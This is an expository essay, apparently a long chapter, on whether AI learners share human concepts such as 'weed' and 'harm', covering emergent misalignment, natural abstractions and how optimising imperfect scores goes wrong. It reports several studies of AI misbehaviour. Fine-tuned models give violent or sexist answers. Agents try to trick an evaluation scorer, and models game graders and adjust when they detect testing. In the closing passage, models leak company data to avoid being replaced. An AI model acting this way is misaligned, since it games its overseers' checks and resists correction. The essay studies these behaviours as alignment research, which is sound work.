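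Not every model shows the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it in both training runs for only 2 of 12 open models, which had 235 and 671 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two runs. When asked to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust, the largest model wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. The effect usually appeared late, when the models had already learned most of the coding task, so stopping training early often prevented it. They compared insecure code with secure code, so their results show how common the effect is but not whether a teaching purpose prevents it.

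### What the teaching control leaves open

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained on the teaching version wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original version, but did not show the wider change in behaviour. This rules out the explanation for the control result that the teaching version taught the models less.

However, the wider change sometimes appeared. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they wrapped the same questions in text about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned, including sexist remarks in reply to a question about gender roles. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3 percent. It is hard to explain why mentioning a class would lead to sexist answers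 if GPT-4.1 had simply treated the insecure code as legitimate help for teachers.

Further experiments with GPT-4.1 raise a more serious doubt. The training examples contained the original insecure code, but each began with an instruction telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This also reduced misalignment on the standard questions, though misalignment returned under some other instructions, including harmless ones. So a stated purpose doesn't have to be good to have this effect. It may be enough that the prompt accounts for the flawed code. Training would then change the model's behavior less when the prompt contains no such explanation.

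This explanation still gives purpose some role. In one version, which Nadaf calls the inference account, unrequested flaws are evidence about what sort of author is writing, and a model that has learned to imitate many authors shifts towards one who would also give bad advice about money or medicine. If a teacher asked for the flaws, the request explains them, so they aren't evidence of the author's character. On this account, the model must in some sense group hidden bugs, bad medical advice and praise for dictators as things that the same kind of person would produce. These things don't look alike, so the group would resemble a goal-derived category more than one based on appearance.

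Nadaf tested parts of this account on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The first experiment gave the model identical responses after describing the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. The difference between the resulting internal states was similar across four subjects, including code and sport. When Nadaf removed the directions common to the four subjects throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn, so the intervention may have removed its ability to portray any character.

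The teaching comparison showed only a weak effect in that model. At the first step of training, the original insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code with a teaching purpose. The difference was about 7 percent of the push the two versions shared. By the end of training, it no longer showed in the model's answers. Between 1.8 and 5.2 percent were misaligned after the original version, and between 4.5 and 8.0 percent after the teaching version.

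Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts an evil character. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training prompts in the model's internal states before training. The closer a prompt was, the more malicious the trained model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice. This fits the GPT-4.1 result, where misalignment after the teaching version appeared mainly on prompts that resembled it.

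The form of the data mattered too. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Models trained on advice became considerably more misaligned than those trained on code, with an average difference of 52.5 percent. Training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also produced misalignment, so harmful content wasn't necessary.

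The result that is hardest to explain if models group answers by harm comes from comparing the directions associated with misaligned answers in differently trained models. Identical directions have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones about 0. In one Qwen model, training on bad medical advice and training on unpopular tastes, such as liking bad music, produced directions with a similarity of 0.80. Training on the medical advice and on the same advice written as code produced directions with a similarity of only 0.46. If the shared direction represented harm, the two medical versions should have been more similar to each other than either was to the version trained on unpopular tastes. It may instead represent answers that people would dislike, or partly the style of a chat.

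Both versions of Betley's data consist of code, yet one misaligned GPT-4o much more than the other, so format cannot be the whole explanation. The difference is evidence that information about why someone wants the code can change what a model learns from it. It is much weaker evidence that the model distinguished the two versions by whether they harmed anyone, because a malicious instruction could have a similar effect to a teacher's request.

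An experiment could separate these explanations by having users openly ask for the insecure code in every example, for a class in one version and to sabotage a charity's payment system in the other. Both requests explain the flaws equally well, so if only the sabotage version made the model malicious in unrelated conversations, the purpose would be the likely reason. The requests would need varied wording, and the test questions would need to include some resembling each version. Misalignment that appeared only in conversations about classes or charities would suggest that the model had learned when to misbehave rather than what the code was for.

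## Whether a learner with other purposes would form human categories

All the models in these experiments learned from text that people wrote. A learner with other purposes, or with no people in its data, might form different categories from ours even if it agreed with us about every example we had shown it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in two posts from August 2008 that it would differ from us on the categories people care about most. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, thinks that any good predictor would form most of the concepts people use.

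### Three smiles and eight other pictures

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than any human, so a molecular smiley would not fool it.

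To show what is wrong with this answer, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that has learned from eleven labelled pictures: three smiles, four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car. The machine later comes across a smile, two frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories (which assemble objects molecule by molecule) and two molecular smiley faces. The trainer wants it to pick out only the new smile, but it might also pick out the molecular faces. Both choices agree with every label, and the labels alone rule out none of the 2¹¹, or 2,048, ways of sorting the eleven new things into smiles and non-smiles.

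A larger training set would not remove the difficulty. A picture 256 pixels on a side, in which each pixel is either black or white, has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures and 2ᴺ ways to divide them into smiles and everything else. Someone would have to label all N pictures to single out one division by examples alone.

How the machine classifies a new picture therefore depends on its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that lead a learner to favour one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. The correct classification depends on what the trainer wants. Yudkowsky points out that someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but Hibbard would not want his machine to count her, because it could then satisfy its values by printing posters of smiling faces.

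### Poisons, paperclips and frozen brains

In the other post, *Unnatural Categories*, Yudkowsky asks what makes something a poison. Hemlock and cyanide share no obvious feature that carrots lack, but we can test for poison by giving someone a dose and seeing whether she dies. This works as long as everyone agrees about who is dead. But one poison might destroy a kidney, while another destroys most of the brain and leaves the body breathing. People call only the second one fatal. Yudkowsky thinks they draw the line there because they care more about brains than kidneys, not because they need it to make predictions.

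The example is weaker than it looks, since anyone predicting what the two victims will do next has good reason to separate them. A case of intermediate brain damage is a better example. Terri Schiavo was a Florida woman with very severe brain damage, whose family fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. A doctor could describe her brain in full detail without settling whether she was still a person in the morally relevant sense. A machine couldn't learn the answer from pictures of the living and the dead in ancient Greece either, because nobody there was on life support, so the considerations that life support raises didn't affect who counted as dead.

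Even a category as simple as *paperclip* can be hard to apply. We can usually test whether something is a paperclip by trying to hold paper together with it. But someone who valued paperclips for their own sake might decide, on first hearing of molecule-sized ones, that they were not what she had in mind, and no experiment on the molecules would reveal that.

Yudkowsky later restated the argument in terms of how long a message is needed to convey a value-laden category. A system that models biology well may already have short descriptions of a cancer drug's side effects, but telling it which ones are important would still take a long message. The category *any side effect at all* takes a much shorter message, just as a library of every possible book is easier to specify than a library with one particular book. New cases can also involve considerations that had no influence on the old ones.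 If programmers teach a machine the category *person* from everyday examples, it may classify a frozen brain with rocks because the two are alike by most physical measures, even if someone hopes to revive the brain.

The necessary length of the message depends on what the system already represents. A system that could predict what patients complain about might need only the instruction "avoid the changes that patients would mind". When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories* reopened discussion of the post, a commenter called torekp similarly objected that a learner does not have to share an agent's values to construct the agent's categories. The learner only has to represent the agent and what the agent wants.

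### Concepts that any predictor would need

Wentworth calls his opposing view the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, from AXRP, he divides it into three claims: that many different kinds of learner will converge on roughly the same concepts, that these are mostly the concepts people use, and that they summarise the information that stays relevant at a distance.

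The last part is meant to explain the other two. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) uses the example of a tree. The exact positions of its molecules don't affect anyone across a field, because the jostling of the air in between wipes out their effects. A few facts about the tree do carry that far, and a learner with limited memory benefits from keeping those and forgetting the rest. Wentworth has proved a related result, the telephone theorem. When things interact only with their neighbours, information lasts over long distances only if each step passes it on almost perfectly.

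Wentworth also answers the argument from counting concepts. By his rough count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible apple detectors for a one-megabyte picture, yet a baby learns *apple* from one or two examples. Babies must therefore have strong expectations about which groupings are worth a word, and natural abstractions would explain where these expectations come from. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, adds that neural networks can memorise pictures with random labels but take longer than with real labels, so they also seem to favour some groupings.

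This shows that learning is possible despite a huge number of possible concepts, which Yudkowsky had not denied. It doesn't show that different learners have the same expectations. The baby has a human brain and human wants, and apples are food. Networks that classify photographs have turned out to rely more on texture and less on shape than people do, so a learner can favour structured groupings that differ from the ones people favour.

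*Alignment By Default* extends the hypothesis to values. A system that predicts a world with people in it has to predict what they do, which depends on what they want. It could in principle do this by simulating every molecule in a person, but the simulation would then contain her values with no simple way to find them. Real systems don't have the computing power for that, so they have to summarise. Wentworth expects the summary of a human to include values, much as the summary of a tree includes how it branches. He gave perhaps a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would end up with a simple representation of human values.

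In a later comment he described that figure differently, as his confidence that the hypothesis holds and that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. By then he had raised it to at least 85 percent. He was less certain whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. The rise from 70 to 85 percent therefore does not mean he had become more confident that machines would represent human values.

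In a beet field, the inputs are things like beets, potatoes and blight. Whether something is a *weed* also depends on what the grower wants, so *weed* belongs with the cases Wentworth is less sure about. It also fits badly with another of his arguments. He says in the AXRP interview that most possible goals concern things far away, so averaging over many goals picks out the natural abstractions. This may work for *potato*, since potatoes matter to growers, cooks and beetles. But some goals favour the potatoes and others the beets, so averaging over them would not determine which plants are weeds.

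### Whether *weed* serves enough aims

Philosophers have worked on a similar idea without machines in mind. In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall looks for an account on which natural kinds depend partly on us, but not too much. If natural kinds were simply the categories that best serve our aims, people who cared only about keeping kosher would live in a world with two natural kinds of animal, the pure and the impure. People whose one aim was to pick out three particular ceiling fans and a geranium would have to recognise those four things as a natural kind. She finds this unacceptable, so she counts only the aims of inquiry, such as describing, predicting and explaining, and requires a category to serve most of a wide range of inquirers whose interests and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours.

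Categories that pass are bottlenecks, meaning that inquirers with different starting points all end up with them. She gives two reasons why such categories exist. Properties come in clusters, so two biologists who study different features of the same animals will often draw the same boundaries. Some things are also useful in many explanations, as neurons are in explaining the behavior of both snails and seals. Convergence has limits, though, since someone interested only in how teeth wear down might group animals by where they live and what they eat, regardless of species.

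*Weed* probably fails Franklin-Hall's test as a category of plants. The grower's wish for a clean field is a practical aim, which the test does not count, and knowing that a plant is unwanted tells a botanist little else about it. An ecologist with no interest in farming might well form a neighbouring category, *plants that thrive in disturbed soil*, since many of these grow fast and produce a lot of seed. This category would cover many common weeds but get the hard negatives wrong. It would group a stray potato in a beet field with potatoes that a farmer had planted, and it would include thistles that a grower is keeping for the bees.

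The category *weed* is much more useful for explaining what farmers do. It helps predict where a farmer will hoe, what she will spend on herbicide and why she is annoyed with her neighbor. An economist, a historian and a machine that predicts text could all use it. An inquirer with no interest in farmers would have no use for the category, and Franklin-Hall's account gives no reason to expect that inquirer to form it.

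### What two learners are bound to share

More recently, Wentworth and David Lorell have made this dependence on the data mathematically precise using what they call natural latents. A latent is a variable that a learner infers rather than observes, such as a plant's species. For a learner that observes a plant's leaves and roots, the species is a natural latent if knowing it means the learner can learn nothing more about the roots from the leaves, and if the learner can work out the species from the leaves alone or from the roots alone.

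Suppose another learner makes the same predictions but uses a different latent, M, which also accounts for everything the leaves reveal about the roots. Then M must determine L, for the following reason. The value of L that someone works out from the leaves, f(X₁), always equals the value that she works out from the roots, g(X₂):

f(X₁) = g(X₂) = L

Given M, the leaves and the roots are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so L has only one possible value for each value of M. Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, so the conclusion also holds approximately.

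Species comes close to meeting both conditions. *Unwanted* does not if the learner sees only leaves and roots, because neither shows what the grower wants. But if X₁ is what she says about the plants to a neighbour and X₂ is what she does with her hoe, each reveals what she wants, and what she wants explains why the two are related. A purpose can therefore be a natural latent in data about people even if it is not one in data about plants.

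The theorem assumes that both learners predict the same observations, so it does not apply to a machine that ignores what farmers do. Wentworth acknowledged in the AXRP interview that his mathematics did not yet address which kinds of agent would converge. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation accounts for a learner's interests more explicitly. It compares ways of organising information by how much a learner has to look up to answer each of a given set of questions. Efficient ways of organising information for the same questions are similar. Learners with different purposes may ask different questions, in which case the result does not guarantee that their concepts will match.

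### Electrons and affordances

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about AI to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which he thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects. He gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right. As evidence of Yudkowsky's view, he quotes an earlier statement that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

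Yudkowsky replied under the post with a more moderate prediction. He would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons, because that part of its thinking is purely predictive. He expects concepts about affordances and actions to diverge more from human ones, and reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker itself works, to diverge most. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand". A machine that never experiences effort might lack this concept and instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them.

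There is little evidence yet for or against the middle part of this prediction. The vision networks that did worse on affordances than on objects seem to support it, but their training explains at least part of that gap.

The claim about reflective concepts is harder to apply to a machine that predicts people. Whether a grower calls a plant a weed depends on what she wants, but to the machine, her wants are facts about the environment, like the weather. Several commenters under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* make versions of this point. One notes that a teacher who knows the right answer to a problem can better predict students' mistakes, and expects that a machine would likewise predict people better if it represented the values they try and often fail to express. Another argues that a machine whose concepts had nothing in common with ours could not understand our physics books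 and would have to rediscover science by itself.

Wentworth accepted part of Yudkowsky's point in a later reply. An AI might represent *easy for a human to understand* in order to predict humans, but it probably wouldn't use that concept in its own thinking the way humans do. The same distinction applies to *weed*. A machine that grows plants for fuel might aim to produce as much dry matter as possible. If that goal replaced g in C(x, k, g), the machine's category of plants to remove could include every beet in the field. The machine could also represent which plants the beet grower next door wants to remove, and it would have to keep the two categories separate.

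### What the chatbots' answers show

Yudkowsky mocked the hope that "simple little words" such as *good* could supply everything a programmer wanted once a network had seen some examples. He compared this to making a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing games. Sixteen years later, a reader commented on the post that neural networks now play chess after training on games or positions. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who comments as TurnTrout, replied that the simple words had turned out to work too. He thought the argument from counting concepts had made Yudkowsky too pessimistic about the inductive biases of real networks. Turner also asked a language model about the molecular smiley faces, and its answer distinguished them from what people want.

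One commenter answered that a model trained to get high scores from human raters would say this whatever its goals were. Another pointed out that the model could not get high scores without learning what the raters have in mind, and the post had said that this category was hard to convey. Turner's example is therefore evidence about what the model represents, though it doesn't settle what the model would do with more power.

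The molecular smiley face is only one example, and an unusually easy one, because people were discussing it online before language models existed. A cleaner test would use borderline cases that nobody had written about. A researcher could train a model only on text from before 1950, when life support was rare, then describe a patient like Terri Schiavo and ask what the family and doctors should consider. The model could not repeat the later debate, so it would have to extend older ideas about life and death to a new situation. Because people still disagree about such patients, the researcher should check whether the model raises the considerations that mattered in that debate, not whether it reaches a particular verdict.

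The success of chatbots does not show that Hibbard's proposal would have worked. His machine would have learned from faces, voices and body language, whereas a chatbot learns from text in which people explain that a smile can be false and that a drawing of a smile doesn't make anyone happy for long. Yudkowsky may have been right that labelled faces do too little to specify which concept to learn, and Turner may also be right that written language specifies it much better.

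### With and without people in the data

The dispute mixes the claim that a predictor of human text has to model human purposes with the claim that a learner would form human categories even without any people in its data.

Good evidence supports a modest version of the first claim. Chatbots can explain why wine is a bad present for someone who has stopped drinking, and it is hard to see how they could do this without representing what people want in some form. But "has to" is too strong, because Wentworth's simulation of every molecule would predict what people write without any simple representation of their purposes. The claim therefore depends on the model's limited capacity. A model might also track what people say about purposes more closely than the purposes themselves. The best tests for distinguishing these possibilities would change only the goal, and nobody has yet run them.

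The evidence for the second claim concerns other kinds of category. Researchers have found similar internal features, such as detectors for edges and for the boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in separately trained vision networks. But people took most of the photographs these networks learned from, and people photograph what interests them. Even if a network trained on footage from an uninhabited planet developed the same detectors, we still wouldn't know whether it would form the category *weed*. The weed detectors trained on species labels are more relevant, since engineers had to specify separately which plant was unwanted.

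*Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* gives a reason to doubt that language models are evidence for the second claim at all. It calls them "epistemically parasitic" because people learn categories by acting on things and finding out when they are wrong, whereas the models take over the results. Whether or not this prevents the models' words from being about the world, it describes well how they got the category *weed* from gardeners who had already sorted the plants.

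A simulation could test the second claim more directly. Researchers could train some learners on records of plants growing in many gardens, and others on the same records with the gardeners' actions included. They could also reward some learners for collecting fuel and others for making honey. They would then introduce a new gardener with unusual tastes, show the learners a few plants she wants removed, and count how many examples each learner needs to predict the rest. If the learners that had seen gardeners needed far fewer examples, whatever they were rewarded for, then having people in the data would matter more than sharing their purposes.

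Wentworth doesn't need the second claim. He grants that people who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but says they would recognise it as a distinct thing as soon as they saw it. A machine that had never observed a farm might learn the concept *weed* almost as quickly by watching a farmer hoe, since she shows which plants she wants gone each time she removes one. *Harm* would probably take longer, because people often fail to avoid what harms them and disagree about what does.

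## What follows for teaching machines human values

A machine that can predict which plants a farmer will hoe has something close to the concept *weed*. But people usually want the machine to do more than predict, such as pull up the weeds and leave the beets, or give advice that doesn't hurt the person who asked for it.

Suppose a language model has the concept *harm* and would sort new cases about as well as a careful, well-informed person. Its developers would still have to pick out that concept from others that closely resemble it, make the model's behaviour depend on it, and keep it accurate while the model or the training process searches hard for high scores.

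### Harm and its near neighbours

A woman who takes the contraceptive pill asks an assistant for a herbal remedy for low mood, and it suggests St John's wort, which can make the pill less effective. A rater who doesn't know this may approve of the harmful answer, so what is harmful can differ from what raters would call harmful.

These two concepts agree in most training examples. Where they disagree, training on ratings favours the wrong one because it rewards a model for matching the raters' beliefs even when those are false, as with Poland's capital. More ratings from the same people would not help. Probes for harm have also often detected other similar concepts, such as *sounds harmful* and *request that an assistant should refuse*.

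The concept a model ends up using depends partly on how easy it is to learn. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests several kinds of values that training might favour. One kind is values that are common in the pre-training text, because the model only has to learn a pointer to something it already represents in detail. That would favour *harm*, since people have written far more about harm than about raters. Another kind is values the model can apply to what it directly observes, which would favour *sounds harmful*. Forethought also considers a model that learns most of the intended values, with exceptions wherever breaking them earns a lot of reward. Such a model would be hard to tell from a good one in any test where causing harm didn't earn much reward.

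Developers can separate some of these neighbouring concepts by looking for cases that fit one but not another. A pharmacist could check a sample of the answers that raters approved and relabel the one about St John's wort. But this only works for harms that some expert already knows about.

### The pointers problem

Wentworth described a further difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He imagines ranking possible worlds using pictures that a machine shows him. In one world a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but nothing in the pictures draws attention to it, so he ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. If a few pictures from other worlds do show mass graves, he ranks those worlds low, and the machine may infer that he wants genocides kept out of the news.

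He cares about the genocide, of course, and not about the pictures. But most of what people care about consists of latent variables, which they infer and never observe directly, such as whether a smiling person is happy. Write Z for the latent variables in someone's picture of the world and u(Z) for how good she thinks a situation is. When she ranks worlds or chooses what to do, she can only go by

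E[u(Z) | what she has observed]

which is her best estimate of u, given her own beliefs. What she wants is for u(Z) itself to be high, and she may never find out whether it is. Someone can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily and never learn the answer.

Asking her to rank the machine's possible actions instead of their results doesn't solve this. She can't work out everything an action would lead to, and she may have no concept of some actions. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which would have meant nothing to people before modern times.

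Her behaviour doesn't reveal all of u either. She may care about strangers she can't affect, so none of her choices shows how much. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes that a machine could fill such gaps by inferring some values from others. If a woman wants her neighbours to have clean water because illness is miserable, she presumably wants it for people on other continents too. That seems right, but the machine would still have to know what *miserable* corresponds to in its own model of the world.

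Something a person values may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth asks what a machine should do for somebody who values the happiness of ghosts. A similar problem would arise with a physician in 1700 who wants to balance his patient's four humours. If the machine uses the physician's model of the body, it will bleed the patient, but if it uses its own, there are no humours to balance. Wentworth thinks this problem is general, because a machine that uses a person's model of the world inherits the person's mistakes, while a better model may not include the things that person values.

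The physician's case suggests a partial solution. He wants balanced humours mainly because he wants the patient to be well, and modern doctors still understand what it means to be well. Tracing a purpose back to the purpose behind it will often lead to something that still makes sense after the theory changes. This might not work for the ghosts, if someone leaves out food for her dead grandmother and has no further purpose in doing so.

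Such cases may be uncommon. If Wentworth is right that the inputs to human values are mostly natural abstractions, a machine could represent most of the things people care about. Developers would still need a way to find those representations inside a particular machine.

### What a high score is worth

In practice developers use a stand-in, such as a learned score for harmlessness. Suppose a company has a model write many answers to the same question and keeps the one with the highest score. Let V be how good an answer really is and E the error in its score, so that

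S = V + E

Let V and E be independent, and let both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores S then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the best of 1,000 answers scores about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. Since V and E vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any given score:

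E[V | S] = S / 2

The winning answer therefore has a true value of about 2.3, which is half its score and less than the 3.24 a perfect judge would have found. It is still far better than a random answer, which has an average value of 0, and a longer search finds even better ones.

This last conclusion depends on the shape of the errors. Suppose they follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, so very large errors are far more common. Typical errors are only slightly larger, with half of them within 0.77 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the normal distribution. The table gives approximate averages for the highest-scoring answer.

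| Answers searched | Score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | Score, heavy-tailed errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a company that searches a million answers does worse than one that stops at ten, even though its scores look spectacular. With normal errors, an answer is more likely to reach a very high score through a fairly high value plus a fairly large error than through a huge error alone. With heavy tails a single huge error is the likelier route, and it needs no help from the answer's quality. (If true values had heavy tails as well, searching harder could still pay, because a few answers really would be enormously better than the rest.)

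Nobody knows in general which columns describe a learned harmlessness score, but there are reasons to fear that the last two do. Some probes for harmful requests lost most of their accuracy on unfamiliar text, which suggests that occasional errors can be very large. Harmlessness also has something like a ceiling, because an answer that hurts nobody can't become much more harmless. Past that point, any further gain in the score has to come from error. Squeezing the score into a range from 0 to 1 wouldn't help, because the same answer would still score highest.

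The calculation also assumes that V and E are independent, which makes its result too favourable. It describes a company choosing among existing answers. Training a model to raise its score moves the model towards whatever raises the score, including the scorer's mistakes.

A second score would help if its errors were independent of the first. With normally distributed errors, averaging the two would raise the true value of the best of 1,000 answers from about 2.3 to 2.6. With heavy-tailed errors, taking the lower score would be better, because an answer could then be chosen by mistake only if both scores were far too high. But two scorers trained on the same raters would share errors, such as scoring the St John's wort highly.

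### Knowing and caring

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4's grasp of human values should have changed some people's minds about how hard it is to specify what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had long warned of this difficulty. In Yudkowsky's example, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. His colleague Nate Soares used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*, which keeps filling Mickey Mouse's cauldron until the room floods.

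GPT-4 didn't make mistakes like these. Barnett pointed out that when people asked it whether an outcome was good or bad, it generally gave a reasonable answer. He thought this mattered because a machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 gave explicit judgments when asked, and they were nearly as good as an average person's. He took this as evidence that one of the old problems, writing down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones, was easier than the institute had suggested. He granted that solving this problem would not make a machine care about the function.

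Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the hard part was getting human values into its preferences. He wrote that progress on prediction helps, but only in the way that smooth ball bearings would help someone building a perpetual motion machine.

Much of the argument that followed was about who had said what and when. The more useful disagreement was about what a judge that anyone can query is good for. One commenter summed up Barnett's side by saying that a programmer now has to send only a very short message: call GPT and ask it what's good. Another answered that nobody thinks "dial a random phone number and ask" solves the problem, though that message is just as short.

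The comparison with the phone is a little unfair, because a model can grade millions of answers while another model is in training, which a stranger can't do. But once developers use the judge's verdicts as a training score, the model in training may learn to give answers that the judge wrongly scores highly. GPT-4's good judgment of ordinary outcomes is poor evidence of how it would judge outcomes that a system had selected for their appeal to GPT-4. Barnett seems right that the stand-in for human values had become much better, but that doesn't answer Yudkowsky's worry about motivation.

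It is also unclear what would show that a model cares. Several commenters asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 was only predicting people's preferences and not acting on them. One thought that current models do care about what people want, and that the question is how robustly. That depends on whether they also care about other things, whether they would start seeking approval, and whether their concern would survive if they ran for a long time under much stronger pressure to get results. Researchers can test each of these without first defining caring.

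In a security evaluation, OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents' most common reason for joining in was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). These agents probably had the concept of cheating, since chatbots of the same generation can explain what is wrong with it.

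In Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training on people's ratings, and Geoffrey Hinton argued that such training gives a model an incentive to score highly instead of teaching it to help, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano told the audience that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He also said that systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator appears to be looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

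This account of training could be right even if the date is wrong, because the date also depends on how fast capabilities grow. If the account is right, training has tied models' behaviour to *what the evaluator wants to see*, a concept close to the intended one, even though the models may represent harm perfectly well. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

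### Concepts before values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines need to share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult who both want fair shares may therefore disagree about how to divide the juice, and more lessons in fairness wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the child lacks the concept of volume.

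Fluent language doesn't prove that two speakers share a concept. Rane and colleagues use the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a native speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean *rabbit*, *undetached rabbit part* or *stage in the life of a rabbit*, and Quine argued that the linguist could not tell which from the speaker's behaviour. Rane and colleagues want machines to connect words with sensory experience, as people do, and to correct misunderstandings through conversation.

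In the case of the juice, concepts can come before values because volume doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But *harm* depends on the interests of the person affected, so a learner can't fully learn it before learning about values. Developers could still start with the things that *harm* depends on, such as pain, debt and death. Even so, sharing all of these concepts with us would not give a machine a reason to act on them.

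Shared representations might also make values quicker to learn. Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths trained simulated agents to choose between described actions, with rewards based on people's moral judgments. The more closely an agent's sense of which actions were similar matched people's, the faster it learned and the fewer bad choices it made while learning. This makes sense because a learner that treats reading a friend's diary as similar to opening her letters needs only one correction for both. Similarity between actions is less useful when changing only the goal reverses the right choice. For example, recommending wine to a recovering alcoholic is almost the same action as recommending it to his brother, so the representation would also have to include the person.

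### Asking when the purpose is unclear

A machine that doesn't know someone's purpose can ask. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that OpenAI's first Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, listed asking clarifying questions when necessary as a default behaviour. If 30 percent of a gardener's mint plants are weeds that look like the rest, a robot should ask whenever a question would be less than 30 percent as bad for her as a mistake. If one answer covers a whole bed, asking is almost always worth it.

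Asking the gardener works well for *weed* because she knows what she wants and can say so in a sentence. Asking works less well when the answer depends on something the person can't see, as with the genocide that the pictures left out. A machine that asks about the wrong things will get honest answers that don't help. It may also ask the wrong person. A Dutch beet grower might be happy to leave a few volunteer potatoes standing, but they would spread blight to his neighbours' crops.

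### Stated reasons

Laboratories have started to train models on the reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving from training its model Claude on a simple list of principles to teaching it why it should act in certain ways. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) keeps a few absolute prohibitions but tries to explain them, because the company wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with the reasoning. Anthropic accepts that judgment is less predictable than rules, and prefers clear rules where mistakes would be very serious. OpenAI's Model Spec combines background values with explicit rules, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

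Explaining the reasons behind examples can help a machine learn the intended value, because the examples alone fit too many concepts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then learned from identical conversations expressing the preferences. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the conversations were the same, the documents must have determined which value each copy learned.

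This is a small version of the problem of near neighbours, and stated reasons solved it, at least for a model with 8 billion parameters and two values that are easy to tell apart. *Harm* and *what raters would call harmful* are much harder to distinguish.

In a more serious test, Li and colleagues also put models in charge of a company's email, showed them evidence that they might be replaced, and gave them a chance to prevent it by doing something unethical, such as leaking company data. Two models did so in 68 and 54 percent of cases. After training on documents about their intended principles and then on ordinary conversations consistent with those principles, the rates fell to 5 and 7 percent. With training on conversations that included the model's reasoning, but not on the documents, the rates were 48 and 14 percent. For one of the two models, this difference between the training methods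 disappeared with training on many more conversations.

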